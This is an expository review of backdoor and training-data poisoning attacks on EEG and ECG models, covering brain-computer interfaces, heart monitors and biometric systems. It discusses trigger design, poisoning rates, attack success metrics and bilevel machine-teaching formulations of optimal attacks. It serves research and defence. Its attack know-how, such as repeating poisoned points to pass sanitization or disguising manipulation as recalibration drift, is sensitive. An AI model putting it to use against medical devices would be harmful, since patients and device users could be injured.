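# Backdoor and training-data poisoning attacks on models of physiological and biometric signals

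## Biosignal models, their training data and who can alter it

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model behave as an attacker wants. It can create a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most research on both has dealt with images. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers from 15 years and concentrated on computer vision.

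Biosignals are recordings of bodily activity, chiefly the electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures brain activity at the scalp, and the electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the electrical activity of the heart. Models that process them are used in heart monitors, systems that recognise people, and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain activity into commands or assessments. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, write that manipulated outputs could make a speller produce wrong letters for a paralysed person who relies on it, make a monitor rate a drowsy driver as alert, or make an implanted defibrillator give a painful and needless shock.

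### From electrode to classifier

In a motor-imagery brain-computer interface (BCI), a person steers a device by imagining a movement. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) used a public motor-imagery dataset in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*. Fourteen people imagined moving either the right hand or both feet, 80 times each, while 15 electrodes sampled the signal 512 times a second. The researchers reduced the sampling rate to 128 per second and applied an 8–30 Hz band-pass filter to remove slow drift and artefacts. They then extracted the segment from 2.5 to 4.25 seconds after each prompt and standardised its values.

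The remaining data form a trial, the unit on which a classifier trains. Here, a trial is a grid of 15 electrodes by 224 time points, with a label attached. The label is the movement the person had to imagine, and it comes from the experiment's schedule, not from anyone's reading of the waveform. A classifier then learns to predict labels from trials. It may be a neural network such as EEGNet, a compact design for EEG that learns its filters and its classifier together, or an older two-step combination of a spatial filter (a weighted mix of electrodes, with weights calculated from the labelled training trials) followed by logistic regression. In use, the classifier's output becomes a command to the device.

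ECG models are built the same way, but with fewer channels and a different source of labels. Wu and colleagues describe a network that sorts single-lead recordings of 9 to 60 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise, with an average accuracy of 88% on the first three. Labelling such recordings by hand is laborious, and doing so for the data from millions of wearable devices is impossible. But a specialist can inspect a recorded heartbeat and dispute its label, which is rarely possible with recordings of imagined movements.

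Biometric recognition adds an enrolment stage, in which the system converts a person's signal into a stored template. To authenticate someone, the system compares a new sample with the template of the person they claim to be, and to identify someone, it searches the stored templates for the best match. An attacker can therefore target the data that trained the feature extractor or one person's template.

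### Where other people's data enter

Labelled EEG is expensive to collect, so developers use data collected by others. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) note in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* that developers without a background in neuroscience rely especially heavily on public datasets, ready-made preprocessing code and pre-trained models, and that public EEG datasets come with no guarantee of integrity. An attacker can publish a poisoned one. Users often have to register before they download a dataset, as Meng and colleagues point out, so the attacker may also learn who has downloaded it. People who collect, process or label data within a project have more direct access to it.

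Cryptographic checks show only that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it. The data may already have been bad at the source, as Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) observe in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. They also cite estimates that up to 30% of the labels in existing datasets can be wrong through ordinary error, so a wrong label is weak evidence of tampering.

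Calibration opens another way in. Brains differ so much that a new BCI user normally has to sit through a session that produces labelled trials for tuning the model. Transfer learning shortens or removes this session by reusing other people's recordings. In the version that Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Active Poisoning*, attacked, the user first aligns everyone's data. If a person contributed $m$ trials $X_1,\dots,X_m$, each a matrix of electrodes by time points, the user computes their average covariance matrix $C$ and multiplies every trial by its inverse square root:

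$$C=\frac{X_1X_1^{\top}+\dots+X_mX_m^{\top}}{m},\qquad X_i\;\mapsto\;C^{-1/2}X_i .$$

After this step, every person's average covariance is the identity matrix, so recordings from different people have similar overall spread and similar correlations between electrodes. The new user's trials go through the same transformation, which needs no labels. Poisoned data in a download must still work after alignment, because alignment happens on the victim's computer after the attacker has finished. It did in these experiments, and with 5% of the borrowed data poisoned, accuracy on ordinary trials stayed close to that of a clean model.

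In federated learning, each participant trains a model on private recordings and sends only model updates to a central server, which combines them. Bagley and colleagues warn that a malicious participant can plant a backdoor through its updates, and that a malicious server can plant one in the participants' models. The server cannot easily distinguish a malicious update from a legitimate one that reflects an unusual group of patients.

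If a system keeps learning after deployment, attackers may still be able to tamper with its training data. BCI decoders need recalibration as electrodes shift, medication changes or a disease advances, and an attacker who can supply retraining data can disguise gradual manipulation as this drift. Some biometric systems update a template with samples they have accepted, so an accepted forgery can alter the template.

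### Attacks on training and attacks at test time

The attacker may want to make the model worse overall. Berghoff and colleagues describe this as an attack on availability, and a developer can catch it in testing because accuracy falls. A narrower attack causes errors only on chosen inputs, such as one person's trials or one type of heartbeat, and barely changes average accuracy over a whole test set. A backdoor leaves ordinary performance alone but makes the model assign any input with the trigger to a target class that the attacker has chosen. NIST, the US standards institute, calls these three types availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning in its 2023 taxonomy. Wu and colleagues use "targeted" differently, for any attack that forces a particular output class, including backdoors.

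Meng and colleagues write the backdoor case down compactly. The developer has $N$ labelled trials $(x_i,y_i)$. The attacker holds a much smaller number $M$ of recordings $a_j$, adds the trigger $k$ to each by a function $g$, and labels them with the target class $y_t$. The developer unknowingly trains on

$$\mathcal D'=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\cup\{(g(a_j,k),\,y_t)\}_{j=1}^{M}.$$

The trigger is the one feature that the added trials share and the others lack, so a classifier that fits $\mathcal D'$ learns to associate it with $y_t$. Finding the best poison, rather than a workable one, is a bilevel optimization problem because the attacker must predict which model the learner will fit to the altered data.

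In an evasion attack, the attacker does not interfere with training but computes a small disturbance that pushes a test input across a finished model's boundary between two classes. A backdoor attack also requires a change to the test input, so the two are easy to confuse, but the backdoor attacker created the weakness beforehand and can choose a trigger that is easy to produce.

| Attack | Alters training data | Alters the test input | Result of an ordinary accuracy test |
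|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of accuracy | Yes | No | Visibly lower |
| Error on chosen inputs | Yes | No | Almost normal, unless the test singles out those inputs |
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes, with the trigger | Almost normal |
| Evasion | No | Yes, with a disturbance | Normal |

That convenience matters for signals that unfold in time. According to Wu and colleagues, the first evasion attacks on EEG needed a separate disturbance for each trial and for each electrode, the whole trial in advance, and its exact starting time. An attacker interfering with a live recording cannot meet any of these requirements. Using a repeating pulse as a backdoor trigger removes all four. Wu and colleagues say that a simple square wave also gives evasion attacks these advantages against spellers that detect the brain's response to flickering characters. Those spellers used methods that need no training, so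 an attacker had no training data to poison.

### What the attacker knows and may change

Security researchers usually sort attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and parameters, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as part of the training data. According to the OECD's summary, the current NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats the attacker's knowledge and capability as separate dimensions. For poisoning, it helps to consider the learner, the rest of the training data and the test trial separately.

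Published EEG attacks assume that the attacker knows fairly little about the training data, the model or when a trial starts. Meng and colleagues gave their attacker recordings from one person but no access to the main training set, and let the developer choose any classifier. They shifted the pulse at random in each poisoned trial so that the attacker would not need to know the starting time. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the attacker sees more of the training data because the attacker publishes the recordings that the developer borrows. Some of their methods use the attacker's own model to pick which trials to poison, and the attack still worked when the victim trained a different network.

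Some attacks inject new trials and others modify existing ones. Jiang and colleagues took trials from outside the target class, added the trigger and switched the label, so every poisoned trial had a false label. In a clean-label attack, every altered trial keeps its correct label, so someone who audits the labels finds nothing wrong. Bagley and colleagues report that such attacks exist for EEG. An attack can also produce a mix of false and correct labels. In the motor-imagery experiment of Meng and colleagues, the attacker relabelled all 160 trials of one person as "both feet", which was already the correct label for half of them.

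Injection and modification also lead to different poisoning rates. Meng and colleagues divided the number of poisoned trials by the number of clean ones, which gave 10% in one of their datasets (about 220 poisoned and 2,200 clean). As a share of all training trials, the same attack comes to 9.1%. The difference is small at these levels, but comparisons between papers must account for it.

### Counting success

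Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on test trials without the trigger, and the attacker wants it to match that of an unpoisoned model. Because classes are often unequal in size, many EEG papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. For example, if one in six flashed images is the user's target, a model that always outputs "no" has 83% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

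The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test trials that the model assigns to the target class. Researchers usually leave out trials that already belong to that class, because they would inflate the rate. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, count all the other trials and average over their classes. Jiang and colleagues count only those that the model classified correctly without the trigger, so that ordinary errors are not counted as successful attacks.

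An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the test set has 100 trials of imagined left-hand movement and the attacker's target class is "right hand". Without the trigger, a clean model and a backdoored one each classify 70 trials correctly and the other 30 as "right hand". Adding the trigger doesn't change the clean model's outputs, but it makes the backdoored model classify 60 of the 70 correct trials as "right hand". The 30 original mistakes stay the same.

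| | All 100 left-hand trials | Only the 70 classified correctly without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 of 100 = 30% | 0 of 70 = 0% |
| Backdoored model | 90 of 100 = 90% | 60 of 70 = 86% |

Under the first way of counting, an attack that failed completely would still score 30%, so a paper should report the attack success rate of the same trigger on an unpoisoned model as a baseline. In the 2024 study by Meng and colleagues, one traditional classifier assigned 93.6% of triggered trials to the target class after poisoning, compared with 38.6% for the same kind of classifier trained on clean data.

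The baseline is still needed after the misclassified trials are dropped, because a strong trigger can make a clean model misclassify trials by itself. When Meng and colleagues raised the pulse amplitude in their 2020 experiments, the baseline for one network and dataset rose from 6.9% to 28.3% without any poisoning. They do not state clearly which trials they count. One model reached 54.4% accuracy on the two equally common imagined movements, with a baseline ASR of 0.6%. If that rate covered every hand trial, and the pulse had little effect on a clean model, the model would have been right on about 99% of hand trials and 9% of feet trials. It seems likelier that they excluded trials the model already got wrong, in which case their rates are comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues but not with the 2024 ones.

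### What sets biosignals apart

Biosignal datasets contain recordings from few people, so one dishonest volunteer can produce a poisoning rate that would take a huge number of forged pictures in a large image collection. The EEG studies above used 7 to 16 subjects per dataset. In the 2020 motor-imagery experiment, a single contributor's 160 trials equaled 9.6% of the clean training trials.

Accuracy is also low, and it varies from person to person. Meng and colleagues (2024) found that EEGNet detected the brain's response to a rare stimulus with a balanced accuracy of 80.7% when trained and tested on the same person, and 63.0% when tested on a new person. Guessing gives 50%. Across the four two-class datasets used by Jiang and colleagues, clean models scored between 61% and 76% on new people. A user whose device is wrong on every third or fourth trial has little reason to suspect an attack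 after one more error, and a developer who sees accuracy drop by two points can explain it in many innocent ways.

Visual inspection is less useful for detecting poisoned biosignals than poisoned photographs. Meng and colleagues note that users seldom inspect raw EEG and could not easily tell a valid signal from an invalid one if they did. ECG is easier to read, but inspecting it still offers limited protection. Wu and colleagues describe an evasion experiment in which two medical specialists could not see the alterations, although these changed the model's diagnosis for 74% of the recordings it had first classified correctly. The experiment altered test inputs, but specialists would presumably miss such changes in a training set too.

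### Cases outside the laboratory

The July 2026 review by Bagley and colleagues contains no documented case of anyone poisoning a biosignal model in actual use. It cites only research demonstrations of such poisoning. Its discussion of hardware, by contrast, includes real events, such as intelligence agencies intercepting network equipment in transit and fitting it with monitoring devices.

It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of known attacks is. Perhaps nobody has tried, which would be unsurprising while few people depend on BCIs and an attacker has little to gain. But a successful attack might well have gone unnoticed, because a working backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact and a slowly corrupted decoder looks like one that needs recalibration.

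## Optimal training-set attacks and machine teaching

An attacker who can alter training recordings wants a large effect on the model from a small change to the data. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) formulates this aim as an optimization problem and solves it for three standard kinds of learner. The attacker in that paper knows far more about the victim than the EEG attackers described above. The solution is still a useful standard for judging cruder attacks, and a defender can use it to work out which records a capable attacker would change.

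### The attacker's problem

A learner takes training data $D$ and picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise its own objective $O_L(D,\theta)$. This is usually its error on $D$ plus a penalty on large parameters, called regularization. Write $\hat\theta(D)$ for the parameters it ends up with. The attacker starts from the original data $D_0$ and solves

$$\min_{D\in\mathbb D}\; R_A\big(\hat\theta(D)\big)+E_A(D,D_0)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat\theta(D)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\,O_L(D,\theta).$$

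The attacker's risk $R_A$ measures how far the fitted model falls short of what the attacker wants. If the attacker has a target model $\theta^*$, $R_A$ can be the distance between $\hat\theta(D)$ and $\theta^*$. The effort $E_A$ measures how much the altered data differ from the original, and the attacker wants to keep this difference small to escape notice. The set $\mathbb D$ contains the datasets the attacker can produce, such as all those that differ from $D_0$ in at most $B$ records, or all those that keep the original labels.

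The constraint makes this a bilevel problem, since the attacker can influence $\theta$ only through the data. The learner fits whatever data it receives and doesn't respond to the attacker.

Machine teaching generalizes this problem to any teacher, friendly or hostile. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who knows how to sort rocks into three types but cannot transfer that knowledge directly to a student, so she has to choose rock samples from which the student will infer it. Similarly, a poisoner chooses training data from which a computer will learn a harmful model.

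### Ten heart-rate readings

Suppose a learner estimates someone's resting heart rate by averaging ten readings, which have a mean of 70 beats per minute, and an attacker wants the estimate to be 72. Averaging is a small optimization problem, because the mean is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the sum of $(x_i-\theta)^2$. To raise the mean by 2, the attacker must add a total of 20 beats per minute to the readings. How the attacker divides that total among the readings doesn't change the learner's estimate, but it does change how much effort the attack takes.

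| Measure of effort | Add 2 to every reading | Add 20 to one reading | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 10 × 2² = 40 | 20² = 400 | Spread out |
| Sum of absolute changes | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| Number of readings changed | 10 | 1 | Concentrated |

The optimal attack depends on how the attacker's effort is measured, and that measure should reflect which data the attacker can change and what the defender checks. Adding 2 beats to every reading would pass any test for outliers, but it requires access to the whole dataset. A dishonest volunteer who supplies one reading can only concentrate the change in that reading.

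When harm and effort are added, the attacker may also settle for less than the full target. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to reading $i$, with $R_A=\tfrac12(\hat\theta-72)^2$ and $E_A=\tfrac c2\sum_i\delta_i^2$. The best attack then raises every reading by $2/(1+10c)$. The mean reaches 71.8 with $c=0.01$, but only 71 with $c=0.1$. An attacker who needs exactly 72 has to make it a hard constraint.

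### Computing the attack

For most models, nobody can find the optimal attack by inspection, and testing candidate datasets one by one would require training a new model on each. Mei and Zhu instead calculate how the fitted model changes when the training data change. Their method requires that the attacker change continuous quantities, such as signal values, and that the learner's objective be convex, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum. They left attacks on discrete quantities, such as class labels, to later work.

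Start by replacing the learner's optimization with the condition that its solution satisfies. At the bottom of a smooth bowl the slope is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta O_L\big(D,\hat\theta(D)\big)=0 .$$

Because the objective is convex, every point with zero gradient is a minimum, so the equation describes exactly the models that the learner could fit. If the learner's problem has constraints, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace this equation and add a multiplier for each constraint. Either way, the result is an ordinary optimization problem with equations as constraints and no inner optimization.

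Now change the data slightly. The fitted parameters must shift so that the slope stays at zero, and differentiating the equation gives the size of the shift:

$$H\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D}+\frac{\partial}{\partial D}\nabla_\theta O_L=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial D}\nabla_\theta O_L .$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $O_L$ with respect to $\theta$, which measures how sharply $O_L$ curves. In a direction where $O_L$ is nearly flat, a small change in the data moves the parameters a long way. The other factor measures how much the slope of $O_L$ changes with each entry in the data. The formula requires $H$ to be invertible.

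The chain rule then gives the gradient of the attacker's whole objective, and the attacker steps downhill:

$$\nabla_D O_A=\Big(\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta R_A+\nabla_D E_A,\qquad
D\leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbb D}\big(D-\alpha\,\nabla_D O_A\big).$$

$O_A$ is the sum of risk and effort, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection replaces the result with the nearest dataset that the attacker can produce. (Mei and Zhu print a plus sign before $\alpha$, but a step that lowers the objective needs a minus.) The attacker then fits the learner's model to the new data and repeats the procedure until the objective stops falling.

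In the heart-rate example, $O_L=\tfrac12\sum_i(\theta-x_i)^2$, so the slope with respect to $\theta$ is $10\theta-\sum_i x_i$. The Hessian is 10 and the derivative of the slope with respect to each reading is $-1$, so $\partial\hat\theta/\partial x_i=1/10$. The gradient of the attacker's objective at the start is $(70-72)/10=-0.2$ for every reading, and a step of size 1 raises each of them by 0.2. All ten readings keep moving together, which is the spread-out attack that squared effort favours.

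### Wine, spam and a frozen lake

Mei and Zhu tried the method on a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that penalises training points on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. The data were 1,600 wines with 11 measurements each, split into better and worse by a quality score. The fictional attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only measurement that correlates with quality, so the target was a second SVM trained on labels that depended on alcohol alone. The attack reduced the risk to about zero with an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point that the target model would classify without penalty, needed 515. The derivation also shows that a small change to a wine affects the SVM only if that wine already incurs a penalty, so the attacker gains nothing from small changes to the others.

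In the logistic regression experiment, the data were 4,601 emails described by 57 word and character frequencies, and the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the informative word "credit". Setting the word's frequency to zero in every email achieves this with an effort of 390, while the optimized attack needed 232. The optimized attack lowered the frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate email, so the word no longer separated the two classes and the filter stopped using it.

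These reductions of 28% and 41% are relative to simple baselines, and the attacker could edit the measurements of every record and knew the learner's regularization setting. Mei and Zhu measured how close the fitted weights came to the target, not how many new wines or emails the poisoned model got wrong. The experiments show that the method finds small edits, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who controls 5% of the data, the usual situation in the EEG studies.

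The third experiment shows the effect of the effort measure on real data. A line fitted to the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000, has a slope of −0.1, a sign of warming. The attacker may alter the recorded days and wants a slope of at least zero. This problem has an exact solution, so Mei and Zhu didn't need gradient steps. With squared effort, the attack tilted the whole record by changing nearly every year's value, while with absolute effort it made one large change, to the last year's value.

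The difference arises because the fitted slope is a weighted sum of the yearly values, in which year $t$ has the weight $(t-1950)/85{,}850$. Years near the ends of the record therefore affect the slope most, and the middle year has no effect. If the slope is exactly −0.1, the squared-effort attack adds $0.1\,(t-1950)$ days to each year, which is 5 days more in 2000, 5 fewer in 1900, and 255 days of change in total. Changing only the value for 2000 has the same effect on the slope with 172 days of change. In the heart-rate example, absolute effort was the same whichever reading was changed because all ten had equal weight, but in most fitted models the records have unequal weights.

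Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts examine extreme records first, because the absolute-effort attack altered the most extreme one. This would work well against an attacker who adds 172 frozen days to one winter, but much less well against one who never changes a year by more than five days.

### Teaching dimension

The teaching dimension of a target model is the size of the smallest training set from which a given learner arrives at that model and no other. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate it with a classifier that labels the integers from 1 to 10 as negative below some threshold and positive from the threshold up. Two examples are enough to teach a threshold of 9, with 8 labeled negative and 9 labeled positive. No single example is enough, so the teaching dimension is 2. For a threshold of 11, where every integer is negative, the teaching dimension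 is 1, because the learner only needs to see 10 labeled negative.

Learning takes far fewer examples when they are chosen deliberately than when they are sampled at random. Zhu and colleagues compare three ways to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Random sampling takes about 1,000 examples. A learner that chooses which points to have labeled can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only 2, placed close together on either side of it, however fine the precision.

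Liu and Zhu derived the teaching dimension for learners that select one model by optimization. Ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) needs one example if the model has no intercept and two if it has one, regardless of the number of features. The same counts hold for an SVM if only its decision boundary matters, but teaching it exact weights can take more examples. Without an intercept, exact weights require $\lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ examples, rounded up, where $\lambda$ is the regularization strength and $\theta^*$ is the vector of target weights. Large target weights need several examples because the penalty shrinks the weights toward zero and each example can offset only a limited amount of that shrinkage.

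Teaching dimension assumes a learner with no other training data, but a poisoner's examples are usually mixed with clean data. Suppose a learner estimates heart rate as the mean of its readings, and an attacker wants the estimate to be 72 beats per minute. If the learner has no readings, one reading of 72 is enough. If it already has ten readings with a mean of 70, the attacker's extra reading must be 92. With 1,000 clean readings at the same mean, it must be 2,072, which is physiologically impossible. If the system rejects readings above 180, the attacker needs 19 extra readings, a poisoning rate of 1.9%.

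Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, show that for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, repeated as often as the budget allows, to do as much damage as any more varied set. In their experiments, adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, even though the defender removed anomalous points before training. Repeating the points helped them pass this filter, because a point with several copies nearby doesn't look isolated.

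### Learners that update in sequence

Many systems adjust their parameters a little with each new example and never refit from scratch, and a BCI decoder that recalibrates during use may work this way. The attacker must then choose the order of the examples as well as their content. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats this as a problem of steering. The current model $w_t$ is the state of the system, the training example $u_t=(x_t,y_t)$ is the control input, and the learner's update rule describes how one state leads to the next:

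$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,x_t,y_t),\qquad
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\; g_T(w_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}g_t(w_t,u_t).$$

Here $\ell$ is the learner's error on one example and $\eta_t$ is the learner's step size. The running cost $g_t$, which corresponds to $E_A$, is the effort spent on example $t$. The terminal cost $g_T$, which corresponds to $R_A$, measures how far the final model is from what the attacker wanted. Mei and Zhu's problem is the special case with a single step, in which the control input is an entire training set.

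The timing of an altered reading can matter even for a heart-rate monitor. Suppose each new estimate is nine tenths of the old estimate plus one tenth of the newest reading. Over ten readings, adding 20 beats per minute to the last one raises the final estimate by 2. Adding 20 to the first raises it by about 0.8, because each later update shrinks the effect by a tenth. An ordinary average of the same ten readings would not depend on their order.

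Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, looked for the shortest sequence of examples that moves a learner from one given model to another. Their learner fitted a line by gradient descent with small steps. A greedy strategy, which always picks the example that brings the next model closest to the target, took 219, 241 and 310 examples in three tasks. Planning the whole sequence cut these to 151, 153 and 259. The planned sequences moved the model along routes that looked circuitous, so someone who watches a model for steady drift toward a bad state could miss a well-planned attack in its early stages.

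Lessard and colleagues also proved that some optimal route always lies in a plane, however many parameters the model has, which makes the search much easier. This result holds only for a least-squares learner in the limit of very small steps. The conditions they used are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal route, and in one case two routes of different duration both satisfied them.

Their teacher also controls every example. A real attacker has to act while clean data keep arriving and can't know what comes next. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) treats the future data as random and lets the attacker either plan with a model of the learner or learn a strategy by trial and error. Both versions did nearly as well as an attacker who knew the data distribution in advance.

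### A backdoor as a condition on the fitted model

None of this requires the attacker to name a full set of target parameters. Zhu and colleagues let the attacker state a condition $\Psi$ that the fitted model must satisfy, and then look for the smallest change to the data that brings it about:

$$\min_D\;\lVert D-D_0\rVert\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Psi\big(\hat\theta(D)\big)\ \text{is true}.$$

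Their example requires the model to give one particular test item a label of the attacker's choice. For a backdoor, the condition has two parts, one for trials with the trigger and one for trials without it. In the notation used earlier, with trigger $k$, trigger function $g$ and target class $y_t$, an attacker who holds $n$ trials $x_j$ with correct labels $y_j$ can write this as a risk:

$$R_A(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(\theta;\,g(x_j,k),\,y_t\big)+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(\theta;\,x_j,\,y_j\big).$$

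The first sum is small when the attack success rate is high, the second is small when clean accuracy is high, and $\gamma$ sets their relative importance. A complete solution would choose the trigger, the trials to poison and their labels together, accounting for how the learner fits the resulting training set.

A linear classifier scores a trial as $w^\top x+b$ and chooses the target class if the score is positive. Adding the trigger $k$ changes every trial's score by the same amount, $w^\top k$. To meet the condition, the attacker needs poisoned data that make this amount large enough to outweigh the most negative score of an ordinary trial. If ordinary trials contain almost nothing that resembles $k$, the learner can give $k$ a large weight without changing its decisions on them. This would explain how a model can respond to an unusual trigger and still have normal accuracy on clean trials.

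Published backdoor attacks on EEG mostly skip the optimization. Meng and colleagues chose their pulse by hand and did not calculate which model the learner would fit, or whether another pulse or fewer trials would have worked as well. *Data Poisoning Attacks on EEG Signal-based Risk Assessment Systems* (2023) uses two kinds of label flipping, which also follow fixed rules but involve no trigger. The active-poisoning study by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to optimization because its attacker uses a model to rank trials, but ranking is still a heuristic. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes poisoning in general as a bilevel problem that most methods address with heuristics.

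Such heuristics need no knowledge of the learner, and the pulse worked on several kinds of classifier. But their success rates are only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. With the same budget and goal, an attacker who could solve the full problem would do at least as well, perhaps with far fewer poisoned trials. A defence that stops hand-made pulses has therefore not been tested against the worst case.

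### If the attacker misjudges the learner

Mei and Zhu call full knowledge of the learning algorithm a strong assumption. An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how teaching can fail when the teacher is wrong about the learner. A teacher wants a ridge regression with one weight to learn $\theta=1$ and believes that its regularization strength $\lambda$ is 1. The weight learned from a single example $(x,y)$ is $xy/(x^2+\lambda)$, so the teacher supplies $(1,2)$ and expects $2/(1+1)=1$. If $\lambda$ is actually 2, the learned weight is 2/3.

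While the strength is unknown, no finite training set can teach the exact target. The attacker can instead look for data that work tolerably well against the worst plausible learner or on average across plausible learners. If the system answers queries, the attacker can also feed it a few examples, observe its predictions and update the guess. An attacker who knows nothing about the algorithm can still search by trial and error, submitting data and measuring the result, but this takes many training runs.

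This matters less for a backdoor than the ridge example suggests, because the attacker doesn't need exact parameters. Many different models can satisfy $\Psi$, and any of them will do.

### Local optima and deep networks

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) points out that the attacker's problem is usually non-convex even when the learner's is convex. Following the gradient may therefore lead to an attack that no small change improves but a quite different one would beat, and "optimal" is then too strong a word for it. Mei and Zhu avoid this problem in two of their three cases. They report a proof that their SVM attack is convex, and the lake attack has an exact formula.

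Attacks that select from a finite list of options need other methods. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) identifies a family of NP-hard attacks with diminishing returns, where each further change adds less than the one before. This property limits how far an attacker who picks the best remaining change at each step can fall short of the optimum. Newer solvers for continuous problems still work at a modest scale. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) tests poisoning of a regression model, with a limit on changes to the recorded responses, on instances with 100 training points.

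The derivation itself fails for neural networks. Their objectives have many minima and other points of zero slope, so the optimality condition does not determine which model training will produce, and two runs on the same data can produce different models. The Hessian may not be invertible, and for a network with a million weights it would have a trillion entries.

*From Data to Rewards* (2025) sorts workarounds for bilevel problems into three groups. The first records the learner's training steps and differentiates back through them, which takes a lot of memory. The second treats training as a black box and searches without gradients, which is impractical when there are many quantities to choose. The third keeps the implicit formula but solves a linear system instead of inverting $H$. For poisoning, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes back-gradient descent, which approximates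 the bilevel solution without fully solving the learner's problem.

Koh and colleagues developed another attack on linear models. The attacker first looks for decoy parameters that fit the training data well but perform badly on test data, and then looks for poisoned points that would make the learner arrive at those parameters. Once the decoy parameters are fixed, the remaining step is a machine-teaching problem with a known target, which takes much less computation to solve.

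The best evidence that approximations can work on deep networks comes from images. *MetaPoison* (Huang and Geiping, 2020) approximated the bilevel problem using only first derivatives and outperformed earlier clean-label attacks by a large margin. Its poisoned images also worked on networks whose designs and training settings the attacker didn't know, and on models trained by a commercial Google service. These results weaken the objection that a bilevel attacker must know the learner exactly, at least for image classifiers.

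A closer approximation to the bilevel problem doesn't always give a stronger attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* reports a benchmark in which Witches' Brew, a method that matches the gradients of the poisoned and target samples, did best on small images for networks trained from scratch, but Bullseye Polytope beat it on larger images. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) covers work by Fowl and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples, which are normally used for evasion and can be computed without solving a bilevel problem, can make more effective poison than earlier methods.

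### Biosignal models

No bilevel attack on an EEG or ECG model has turned up in the published literature, though one may exist. The closest clinical case uses health records. *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that tries to change a model's prediction for a chosen record by adding altered copies of similar records to the training data. It picks the target's nearest neighbours, uses a gradient to choose the most promising changes, retrains the model and repeats until the prediction flips. On the health records, this took between 4 and 10 rounds on average and added samples amounting to 1.2% to 2.9% of the dataset. Because the search is greedy, fewer samples might have been enough. The attacker also needs the training data and the model's architecture. The entries in these records are categories, whereas an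 EEG or ECG trial is a continuous signal.

Continuous signals should make the problem easier in one respect, because gradients apply to them directly. A logistic regression on fixed ECG measurements would meet all of Mei and Zhu's requirements. EEG pipelines are harder because, in the traditional two-step method, poisoned trials change both the spatial filter and the classifier that follows it, and an optimal attacker would have to differentiate through both. If the victim aligns each person's data first, the alignment matrix also depends on the poisoned trials.

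EEGNet is probably small enough for this kind of attack. It is a compact network, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) runs its poisoning tests on logistic regression, a simple multilayer network and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers. Producing the optimized change physically may be a bigger obstacle than model size. The change could be a different faint waveform on every electrode in every poisoned trial. An attacker who edits a file before publishing it could make such a change, but one who has to add the trigger to a live recording would struggle to do so. A realistic version of the problem would limit $k$ to signals that an attacker can inject during a recording, and optimize only the rest.

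## Pulse triggers in EEG

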